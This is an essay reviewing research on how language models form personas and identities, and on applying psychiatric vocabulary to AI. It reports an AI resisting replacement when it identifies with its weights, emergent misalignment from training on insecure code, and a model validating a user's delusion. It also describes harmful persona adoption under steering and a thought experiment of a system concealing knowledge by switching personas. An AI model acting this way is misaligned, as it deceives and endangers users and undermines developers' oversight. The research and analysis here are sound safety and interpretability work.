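*The Artificial Self*, an essay and research paper on how AI systems conceive of themselves, discusses what the word "I" refers to when an AI uses it. The word could mean the weights, the persona, one conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a series of models such as successive versions of Claude, or all the copies now running. An AI that identifies with its weights might resist being replaced by a newer model, while one that identifies with the whole series could see replacement as growing older. The paper reports that telling a model to adopt a different identity from this list can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

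A commenter on the essay objected to its assumption that people readily form a single, coherent identity. The commenter agreed that most people do, but wrote that the exceptions could be informative and that the vocabulary of plural identity might suit AI better than the vocabulary of a single self. This vocabulary comes from medical writing and from communities of people who experience themselves as more than one self. The commenter suggested comparing a model's loss of context with dissociative memory loss, and aiming for "functional multiplicity", in which several identities work together without merging.

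The suggestion has an advantage over the credit score analogy, since it doesn't treat having several identities as a defect. A conversation, a persona and a set of weights can all be legitimate answers to "who is speaking?", and they can overlap. The comparison of memory losses is the most useful part, provided it distinguishes the two kinds of loss. Clearing a model's context leaves no conversation for the model to retrieve, whereas a patient who reports amnesia may still have the memory. The comment proposes no experiment, but one based on this difference would test whether the information is still in the system before calling its absence from a reply forgetting.

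### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues hold that a chat model still simulates characters after post-training, and that post-training mainly determines what sort of character the Assistant is. They predict that training a model to give a particular reply to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way.

The best evidence for this comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. In early 2025, a group supervised by Owain Evans trained a model to write insecure code. When they asked it unrelated questions, it sometimes wrote that it wished for the destruction of the world, or named Hitler, Goebbels and Himmler as dinner guests. Evans had surveyed AI safety researchers a week before publication, and Understanding AI reports that few, if any, foresaw the result. The persona selection model easily explains the result as a change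 in the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, so training the model to do this makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Researchers trained a model on the same kind of insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it explicitly, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the original misalignment came from what the code implied about its writer, which the new prompts changed, rather than from writing insecure code itself.

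Marks and colleagues also give milder examples. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When its trainers told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

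They also cite behaviour that seems left over from human characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The sugar example is weak, since people who write about sugar cravings often use phrases like "our ancestors", and a model could repeat them without simulating anyone. The blazer is better evidence, because the model supplied a body and clothes that suited a character making a delivery.

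OpenAI researchers found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they named the "toxic persona" feature. It became more active after training that caused broad misalignment, and the bad behaviour increased when the researchers raised its activation and fell when they lowered it. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so the later training had apparently drawn on a type of character the model already represented. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be biased, because representations inherited from pre-training could be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates.

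### Whether anything besides the Assistant has goals

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. If the Assistant is the only source of goals, developers only need to give it good intentions. If something else in the network has goals, the system could be dangerous even if the Assistant is sincere.

Proposed accounts of what lies behind the Assistant persona range between two extremes. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", a fictional alien creature that AI researchers draw wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has inscrutable goals of its own and performs the Assistant to serve them. At the other extreme, the network resembles an operating system or the laws of physics. It runs the simulation in which the Assistant lives and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might learn to switch personas whenever doing so earns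 more reward, for example by keeping users engaged, even if no persona has that aim. There might also be a second character who plays the Assistant, or a story in which a helpful Assistant later becomes corrupt.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual user and Assistant labels. The model continued it as a fragment of a computer file, much as a base model would. This makes it less likely that the model is a shoggoth with firm goals behind the Assistant persona, because it should have shown some sign of those goals once the persona was gone.

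The other observation is harder to explain if the network only predicts text. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide Claude's task. Heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, a task Claude likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the text just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, it gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the preferred task, whereas the base model typically gave the two results roughly equal probability.

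The coin belongs to the user, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect how it lands. Marks and colleagues think the result fits three explanations and don't choose between them: the network itself may have acquired those preferences, the Assistant's traits may carry over into other characters' lines, or the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

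*The Artificial Self* objects on different grounds. People also infer who they are from evidence, but they have a record of their past behaviour and can reflect on it, so it would be odd to say they select from a fixed range of personalities. The paper predicts that AI systems will get more opportunity to reflect in this way, and that identities copied from humans will become unstable when they do. Marks and colleagues also accept that much more post-training could make their model less accurate, though they had not noticed this during 2025.

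### Roles that follow a cultural template

The persona selection model resembles the sociocognitive account of DID, in which people with real distress take on identities that their culture or a therapist suggests. Marks and colleagues do not draw this comparison, so it rests only on the points below.

The form DID takes follows local expectations, because people use the explanations available to them. In India, a patient typically falls asleep before switching identities, as in popular portrayals of the disorder there. In the United States, the number of identities per patient rose sharply between the 1970s and the 1990s. In cultures with rituals of spirit possession, the identities tend to be spirits.

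Language models also take their characters from what is available. When Claude Opus 4 had to supply a secret goal, it chose paperclips, the goal AIs have in well-known stories. According to *The Artificial Self*, later models have wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT, presumably because so much of the text about AI assistants is about ChatGPT. Researchers can test this influence in a way that would be impossible with patients, because they control all the text a model learns from. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the share of pre-training text that describes AIs behaving badly and got a worse-behaved assistant. More text about AIs behaving well had the opposite effect.

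The comparison has limits. Some clinicians argue that suggestion is neither necessary nor sufficient for DID, so the template may explain the form of the disorder better than its cause. The sociocognitive account also starts with a suffering person who has a life outside the role. It isn't clear what would correspond to that person in a model, which is the same open question as what lies behind the Assistant. Unlike therapists, developers deliberately give the model its role and train it in that role on a great many examples.

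On the sociocognitive account, a patient who learns the role of a person with DID also learns that one identity is expected not to know about the others. A language model has very likely been trained on descriptions of the disorder, including exaggerated ones from novels and films. If a researcher studying memory asks it to speak as two dissociated identities, it can write the amnesia as part of the role. A good imitation would therefore produce a transcript in which one persona knows nothing of the other, whether or not the model has any barrier between their memories.

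### How researchers find a persona in the activations

If personas are real patterns in a model, researchers should be able to find them without relying on transcripts. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for single traits in 2025, which they called persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The rest is automatic. The procedure gathers one set of the model's replies that show the trait and another set that don't, and then subtracts the average activation of the second set from that of the first:

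$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Researchers use the same subtraction to produce a steering vector for a concept such as betrayal, but here they apply it to a way of behaving. They can steer with $v$ to strengthen or weaken the trait, or measure how far the activations point along $v$ as the model writes.

Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, among other traits. Marks and colleagues consider it especially important that system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data all shifted a model's character along the same vectors. This suggests that training a model to be sycophantic and asking it to act sycophantic work through the same mechanism, as the persona selection model predicts. The "evil" vector also broke down into narrower features, such as ones for insults and psychological manipulation, which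 were active on pre-training text of that kind.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from traits to whole characters. They studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat and a cynic would answer differently.

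Another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role, with separate vectors for full and partial performances. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation among hundreds of role vectors.

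In all three models, the direction that accounted for most was the one that runs from ghosts to consultants. When the researchers let each model answer as itself, its activations fell almost at the consultants' end, within 3 percent of the range from the edge. On the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" directly, by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the average of the model's ordinary replies:

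$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, they steered the models along it. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because a model playing one of these usually still identifies itself as an AI. When they told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer, Alibaba. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose. Prompts telling the models to adopt a harmful persona succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time, and steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced this rate.

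The axis seems to predate the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer base models, sentences that began "My job is to" described therapists and consultants more often, and a religious purpose less often. They also found nearly identical main directions in the base version of Gemma. This is weaker evidence than the steering, where the base models wrote the completions themselves, because here the base model processed replies that the chat model had written. Two related networks may well organise the same text similarly.

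### Drift away from the Assistant

To see what happens to a persona over a long conversation, the researchers next had other AI models play users in four settings, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each setting. All three models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation, a user believed that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen was cautious at first, but ended by telling the user, "You're not losing touch with reality."

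Understanding AI explains such cases by the model's own earlier flattery, which stays in its context as Gemma's gloomy answers did. Lu and colleagues' figures suggest that this is at most a partial explanation. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues therefore conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. But users respond to what the model has just written, so the two influences are hard to separate. Researchers could do so by ending many different conversations with the same message.

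The drift can also reverse. Qwen once accepted the role of a broker who helps with insider trading and answered several unethical questions. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought its activations back into the Assistant's range, and when the user asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns. This looks more like a speaker changing manner with the subject than a change of identity.

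A persona can be far from the Assistant without being malicious. In Lu and colleagues' data, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from it, but only the demon gave many harmful answers. Across all the roles, a model's position after one reply correlated moderately (between 0.39 and 0.52) with how often it complied with a harmful request in the next reply. Models very rarely gave harmful answers when they were close to the Assistant.

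Lu and colleagues used this to build a safeguard, which they call activation capping. If $h$ is the activation at a layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable position on it, they replace $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures the model's current position. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of $v$ and raises the position to 5. Capping eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. When the researchers applied capping and replayed the conversation about consciousness, Qwen no longer encouraged the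 delusion.

These are small models by the standards of late 2026, none had training in extended reasoning, and the users were simulated. Within those limits, the experiments support the view that a persona is a position that one network can move into and out of. They provide little evidence about clinical dissociation, because Lu and colleagues measured character and did not test memory.

A developer who would rather shape the persona in training than correct it while the model runs needs to know beforehand what the training will do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will affect its models' alignment. The persona selection model suggests that if training on insecure code can make the Assistant malicious in general, training it to be kind should make it kinder in general. If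 that training changed its behaviour only in the situations it covered, a defender of the theory could say that the language model had inferred a character who is kind in those situations and whose behaviour elsewhere is undefined. But a theory that can explain either result afterwards is of little use to a developer choosing training data.

### What each reading predicts about shared knowledge

A model can hold information in its weights, in the current conversation or in an external memory store. Suppose a researcher asks persona B about something persona A learned or said. On Hu and colleagues' account, what an agent knows should depend on which of these parts it has, whatever persona it shows. On the persona selection model, the network has the information, but the character may or may not have it.

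| Situation | Dissociative agents | Played characters |
|---|---|---|
| B follows A in the same conversation | B has the information, because the text is still there | The network has the information, but B may deny it if the role calls for ignorance |
| B appears in a new conversation with no saved memory | B lacks anything specific to A's conversation | The same |
| A new model plays B but keeps A's memory store | B can use whatever A saved | The same, though B may present it as another character's past |
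| The fact comes from training, and B's character would not know it | B has the information, because the weights are the same | B may deny it or fail to produce it |

Neither reading predicts a barrier between two personas in the same conversation, even though one reading is named after dissociation. To demonstrate compartmentalisation, a researcher would have to show that persona A's information has no influence on persona B while the same network is processing the same text, and B's denial that it has the information can't show this.

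Marks and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment. A model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the 2024 Olympics come up. In the second case, no character would be lying, because Bob doesn't know about those Olympics, but the system would be withholding information it has.

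The persona selection model therefore allows a persona to sincerely deny knowing an answer that its network stores. It is less definite about whether the answer is active while Bob speaks. A fact about the Olympics is stored in the weights, but playing Bob may never activate it. Alice's words from two lines earlier are different, because the network processes them again as part of Bob's context. If personas are played characters, her words should affect what Bob writes even when he says he never heard them, for instance by making him more likely to guess a password that she mentioned.

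## The case against clinical vocabulary

Language models have learned from psychiatric textbooks, questionnaires and patients' memoirs, so a model that can play a character with amnesia can also play one with anxiety or shame. Critics of clinical vocabulary therefore expect models to produce symptoms whenever a conversation prompts them to, regardless of their internal processes.

### Symptoms on cue

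Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients for up to four weeks. They asked the models questions from a public list meant for human therapists, on subjects such as early years, relationships and failure, and reassured them during the sessions. Then they gave the models about twenty standard questionnaires and scored the answers by the rules used for people.

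The researchers had not suggested that training was painful, but the models described it that way. Gemini compared its pre-training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once", described later training in terms of "strict parents", and called its safety corrections "algorithmic scar tissue". In one condition it scored the maximum for trauma-related shame. Grok described frustration at "invisible walls", ChatGPT was more guarded, and Claude refused to play the client.

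Khadangi and colleagues call this "synthetic psychopathology" and argue that it goes beyond role-play, though they don't claim that the models suffer. In a July 2026 revision, they used 525 more sessions to compare three explanations. The models might be following a therapy client's script, building on their own earlier answers, or drawing on a stable way of describing themselves that centres on training, evaluation and constraint.

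When Khadangi and colleagues asked each question in a fresh chat, the same themes appeared about as often overall as when the models could see their earlier answers. The themes grew more frequent over a session only when the models could see those answers. Telling the models that their account was wrong did not detectably reduce the themes, but the correction mentioned training and punishment, which may have kept the models talking about those subjects. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist. The researchers conclude that a stable self-description explains the results best.

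The anxiety scores were much less stable. In 100 of the sessions, the researchers varied the interviewer's manner and ended each one with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety.

| Interviewer's manner | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and trusting | 13.1 | 80% |
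| Reflecting and reframing each answer, as in cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral, structured | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining to engage emotionally | 0.00 | 0% |

The models recognised the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so the difference can't come from some of them failing to notice the test.

These results fit the role-play explanation better than Khadangi and colleagues allow. A chat model has little past to describe except its training, which does involve evaluation and constraint, so an accurate answer would contain those themes too. When the researchers made the models answer in the third person, 99 percent of answers still mentioned limits or constraints, but the shame disappeared. Shame did persist when they banned words such as "training", but the therapist was still present in those sessions. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by telling Gemini that it is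 a retired postal worker and interviewing it warmly. If its anxiety score rose just as much, the score would have little to do with how Google trained it.

The psychiatrist John Torous, quoted in The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026), takes a middle position. He says the study shows that chatbots have biases that can shift with use and over time, whether or not such answers are intrinsic to the models. The table supports at least his claim that the biases can shift with use.

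The questionnaires have a problem of their own. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a personality inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, the inventory mixes items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. If $\bar{R}_f$ is the average answer to the ordinary items, $\bar{R}_r$ the average answer to the reversed ones and $m$ the middle of the scale, then the trait $\hat{\theta}$ and the bias $\hat{b}$ are

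$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1 toward high answers. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models but only 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. It was weaker in the most capable models but still present. The GAD-7 has no reversed items, so it can't separate anxiety from a tendency to give high answers.

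Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, offer a way to test whether a symptom could come from training text alone: they show the prompt to models from other developers and ask them to predict the result. If the predictions are right, the experiment can't distinguish an internal state from a plausible continuation of the text.

In a 2025 experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about events such as a car accident or a military ambush, then fell after a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score, and the models predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 might still have something like anxiety, since a model that did would give the same answers. Two results did not match the predictions. GPT-4's score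 had also fallen after a vacuum-cleaner manual, meant as a neutral control, but Schulz and Scheuber did not find this fall when they repeated the experiment on four models. In the same runs, the relaxation text lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than any model had predicted. They treat this larger fall as a reason to examine Claude's internals, and not yet as evidence of relief.

If training has changed the weights, there is no prompt to show a forecaster. Schulz and Scheuber would instead describe the training to a copy of the model saved before it. If the copy then behaves like the trained model, the description was enough to produce the behavior. They audited 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one, and none had run this test or the one with a forecaster.

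The best reply to this objection is an experiment in which the prompt is identical in every condition and only the activations differ. The training text then predicts the same answer each time, so it can't explain a difference. Concept injection can meet this requirement, though critics have other reasons to suspect that models' reports of injections are artefacts. Steering towards a symptom, as Lee and colleagues did with guilt, remains open to a related doubt, because the vector is derived from text about guilt and may make the model imitate a guilty character it learned from books.

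### No norm of health

Even if an experiment found a lasting internal state that resembled anxiety, the resemblance wouldn't be enough to call it a disorder. According to the American Psychiatric Association's manual, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019), disorders reflect a dysfunction in the processes behind mental functioning and usually involve significant distress or disability. The word "usually" allows for exceptions, such as some manic states, so a model's apparent lack of distress wouldn't rule out a disorder.

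The lack of a standard for healthy function is a harder problem. Wakefield (2017), in *Mental disorders as genuine medical conditions*, defines disorders as harmful failures of functions that natural selection designed. Natural selection did not design language models, so they have no such functions to fail. The Wire Science similarly argues that when a chatbot gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion, it is doing what its developers built it to do, which is to produce a plausible reply when it lacks the data.

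Developers could supply the missing standard of health, but health would then be whatever the developer wants. If a company wanted its chatbot to keep lonely people talking, flattery would be a sign of health. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) leaves room for such a standard. It lists four marks of disorder (deviance, distress, dysfunction and danger) and counts a failure to perform "designated or normal functions" as dysfunction, and developers do designate functions for their models.

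A better reply is to give up the word "disorder" and study induced states. Psychiatry has a precedent in amphetamine psychosis. In 1958, Connell described 42 patients with the condition, whose symptoms looked exactly like paranoid schizophrenia. Later experimenters induced the psychosis in volunteers, who recovered within days of stopping the drug. Researchers could learn about schizophrenia from these volunteers without claiming that they were schizophrenic. Schulz and Scheuber compare a language model with an identical copy that did not go through the experience under study, rather than with a norm of health. Any consistent difference between the two is an effect of that experience, whether or not the difference is unhealthy.

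Lee and colleagues only partly avoid normative language, because their definition of a symptom still includes the word "dysfunctional", which requires a standard for how a model should function. Their measurements don't require one, since the researchers can show that activity along the guilt direction rises and persists without deciding whether it should.

### No single patient

A diagnosis normally applies to a person who persists over time. Some of the questionnaires in the therapy study cover a set period, and Khadangi and colleagues changed "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users". A model without saved memory can't recall those interactions, and a popular model is holding a huge number of them at once, so its answer has to come from something other than memory of them.

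Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, develops the objection in a post about whether chatbots are coherent persons. Successive messages in one chat may go to different servers, each running its own copy of the model. The post compares this to writing to an agency of cloned scriptwriters, any of whom may write the next line. It adds that the model performs the same computation on its own text as on the user's, so it isn't obvious that the model should identify with the assistant's side of the conversation.

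A commenter replied that a simulated brain could run on several computers without splitting the person, and that models can often pick out their own replies in a transcript. The author answered that a model does this by judging whether the text sounds like something it would write, whereas a human speaker doesn't need to check.

The argument about servers is weak because copies that do the same computation on the same text are interchangeable for most experiments. The argument about the model's own text is better. It implies that a model should accept someone else's words as its own if they are similar enough to what it would have written. Researchers can test this by prefilling the model's response with such words.

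An experiment doesn't need a single continuing subject if the researchers specify whether the state they are studying is in the context or the weights. Schulz and Scheuber recommend starting a fresh conversation to find out. If the state disappears, it was in the context, as Gemma's gloom probably was. A state that remains is in the weights, like the malice of the model trained on insecure code. Claims that a treatment has a lasting effect on a model make sense only for states in the weights.

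### Borrowed disputes

Psychiatrists disagree about what produces inter-identity amnesia, and philosophers disagree about whether thought insertion involves a loss of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mental disorder itself "a widely contested concept". Two researchers who call the same model dissociated could therefore mean different things without noticing.

A dispute can also help an experimenter if the rival theories predict different results. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with learned helplessness. Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. Later, when the dogs had a way to end the shocks, they didn't use it. For decades, the standard explanation was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. But passivity might be the default reaction to prolonged shock, which an animal learns to suppress when it has control.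 Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

To distinguish between the theories, Amat and colleagues silenced the part of rats' prefrontal cortex that should suppress passivity if passivity is the default, while letting the rats end shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn the wheel. A day later, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the default theory predicted.

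Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar test of compulsive behaviour in AI agents. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely than healthy people to keep working for rewards after being told that these were now worthless. The patients may have had too weak a grasp of which action earned which reward, or their habits may have been too strong. In an agent that shows the same behaviour, researchers could silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. The agent should then stop working for worthless rewards if strong habits caused the behaviour, and carry on if weak knowledge did. The test requires an agent in which researchers can tell this pathway apart from the one that uses knowledge of actions and their rewards. The result would show which mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour in that agent, but not whether the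 same mechanism produces it in patients.

This reply still depends mostly on planned research. Only three of the 43 audited studies tested a named psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive.

### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Readers can mistake a clinical word such as "hallucination" for an explanation. Integrative Psych (2025) traces the word's psychiatric meaning, a perception with no external stimulus, to the nineteenth-century French psychiatrist Esquirol. In AI, the word covers almost any confident false statement, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* argues that the metaphor obscures what is happening and slows progress towards more reliable systems.

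Some critics want to drop medical terms altogether. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Why “Hallucination”?* discusses Bergstrom and Ogbunu's argument that "hallucination" makes an error sound like an accident in a system that otherwise reports reality. They prefer "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* adds that, on this view, a chatbot is bullshitting even when its output is true.

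Others prefer a different clinical word, "confabulation". *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?* reports that Thornton proposed it in a letter because confabulated statements are made up but usually logical, like an invented reference. According to the software vendor Eastgate Software, the psychologists Wiest and Turnbull have argued for the same word in *NEJM AI*. Brender, replying to Thornton, pointed out that "confabulation" also has unwanted connotations, since it refers to a false memory.

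The choice between these words would matter more if people used them to make different predictions. Taken literally, "hallucination" implies that the model represents something as present in its input when it isn't. That might describe a model that misreports a document it has just read, but not most invented references. "Confabulation" implies that the model lacks a fact and fills the gap with something plausible, so invented references should be common for obscure papers and rare for papers it can describe accurately. "Bullshit" implies that the same process produces references whether or not they are true. If researchers could tell from the activations which references were invented, the model would have information about which were real and be failing to use it. People who use the words seldom commit to any of these predictions, so telling an engineer that a model hallucinated doesn't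 identify what to fix.

Østergaard and Nielbo propose replacing "hallucination" with labels for specific errors, such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization" (Center for Humanities Computing, *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*). These labels don't identify a cause either, but they separate errors that may have different causes.

A clinical word is defensible when it comes with a prediction. Lindsey suggests that a model may be confabulating the suddenness of an injected thought, which implies that the description doesn't depend on what happened in the activations. To test this, a researcher could introduce the vector abruptly in some trials and gradually in others. If the model described the thought as sudden equally often in both, "confabulation" would be the right word.

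### People who have these conditions

Østergaard and Nielbo also call the use of "hallucination" for AI errors potentially stigmatising, and Brender agrees that it "should be abandoned". Readers may come to link a symptom that people live with to a machine that can't be trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychiatric manuals regularly rename conditions, often only to reduce stigma. Hu and colleagues' comparison between rating an AI agent and giving a credit score to a person with DID has the same problem, because it presents the patient as someone nobody should lend money to.

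Researchers could measure how much harm such language does by giving people news stories about the same chatbot error, some with "hallucination" and some with "false statement", and then asking about their attitudes to people with schizophrenia. Even if the effect were small, a news story would lose almost nothing by using the neutral phrase. In research, a clinical term can save time by pointing to a known experiment, which is a reason to keep it if the writer says exactly what is and isn't similar.

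A chatbot that uses the vocabulary itself poses a different risk. Khadangi and colleagues warn that a vulnerable person may come to see a chatbot as a fellow sufferer if it describes its shame and fear. They recommend that chatbots used for mental health support should correct statements such as "I am traumatised" and describe their training in factual terms.

### What neutral words would fix

Described without clinical terms, models in the interview experiment gave higher answers to seven questions after a warm conversation than after a neutral one. This description stigmatises nobody, doesn't rely on a norm of health or a disputed diagnosis, and doesn't appear to explain the result. Those objections are therefore mainly to the clinical words, or to conclusions that the words encourage.

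Renaming the score does not resolve the objection about training text, because that objection is to the experiment. The models may have learned from that text that people tell a warm therapist about their distress. Renaming only partly resolves the objection about the missing subject, because the researcher still has to say whether the effect belongs to the conversation, the persona or the weights.

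The dispute over constructs also arises when researchers use models to learn about patients. Wekenborg and colleagues proposed in 2026 that researchers could try out psychological treatments on language models before testing them on people. They prompted models into states such as sadness and anxiety, and found that a mindfulness exercise lowered the models' ratings of those states. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the exercise also cut the ratings by more than half in models that had not been prompted into any such state. They suggest treating these pilots as forecasts of how patients will respond, which must then be checked in human trials. Replacing "sadness" with a neutral word would not stop a clinician from mistaking the falling scores for evidence that the treatment relieves sadness.

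## What a model detects when it reports an inserted thought

When researchers inject a vector for the concept *bread* into a model and it correctly reports that it detects a thought, the model might represent that it has a thought about bread, or it might register only that its state is unusual. The vector might also make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. Psychiatrists and philosophers have long had a similar debate about what makes an inserted thought seem to a patient to be someone else's.

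### Theories of thought insertion

Patients who report inserted thoughts say that a thought is in their own mind but is somebody else's. The philosophers Stephens and Graham argue that these claims don't conflict, because the patient keeps the sense of ownership and loses the sense of agency. On their account, people feel that they are thinking a thought when it makes sense given what they think they believe and want. If a thought doesn't fit but still seems intelligent, it seems to come from another thinker.

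Critics answer that patients with thought insertion lack ownership of the thought as well as a sense of agency over it. The only part of ownership that clearly remains is that patients find the thought in their own minds. If owning a thought also means being willing to call it one's own, they don't own it, because refusing to call it theirs is the symptom. This is partly a dispute about the word "own", but it does show that a missing sense of agency isn't enough to explain thought insertion, since people feel no agency over a tune stuck in their head and still call it theirs.

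In *Thought Insertion Clarified*, Ratcliffe and Wilkinson argue that both sides are wrong about what seems alien to the patient. They think it is the content of the thought, rather than a stranger's act of thinking, and that the patient experiences this content somewhat like something seen or heard. This raises the question of why someone would experience thinking as if it were more like perceiving. Their view fits the patient who described a television presenter's thoughts flashing onto the mind like pictures onto a screen.

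On another account, the thought has an added feeling of strangeness rather than a missing feature, and the patient explains the feeling by attributing the thought to someone else. Sterzer and colleagues describe a possible cause of this feeling. They argue that in schizophrenia the context predicts the next thought too weakly, so an ordinary thought about bananas stands out as if it came from nowhere.

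The best-known proposed mechanism is the comparator model, which began as a theory of movement. When a person moves an arm, the brain uses a copy of the command to predict how the movement will feel, then compares the prediction with the actual sensation. If the two match, the movement feels self-produced. The psychologist Chris Frith extended the idea to thinking. If the prediction is missing or wrong, a person's own thought should seem to come from outside.

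Unbidden thoughts are a problem for the comparator theory because they are common and rarely seem alien. Nobody intends to remember an embarrassing remark from ten years ago, so there is no prediction for the memory to match, yet people still take it to be their own. People with obsessions also take thoughts they hate to be their own. Intending a particular thought also seems to require already having it. A defender could limit the comparator to deliberate thinking, but patients don't experience inserted thoughts as deliberate, so the theory would no longer cover them. A mismatch may contribute to thought insertion, but something else has to explain why the patient concludes that another person is responsible.

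People notice stray thoughts all the time without drawing that conclusion. The experiments on language models have mostly tested the noticing.

### How concept injection works

To build the vector for *bread*, Lindsey used the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, such as "gondolas" and "vinegar". If $a_c$ is the activation for concept $c$ and $\bar{a}$ is the average, the vector and the injection are

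$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

where $h$ is the model's activation at the chosen layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The best results came from strengths of 2 and 4, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

In the prompt, the speaker claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's turn is just "Ok." The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins at the line break before this question and continues while the model replies.

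Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept. The claim also had to come no later than the concept's first mention. Without that rule, a model could write "bread" under the influence of the vector, read its own word and infer that bread was the injected concept.

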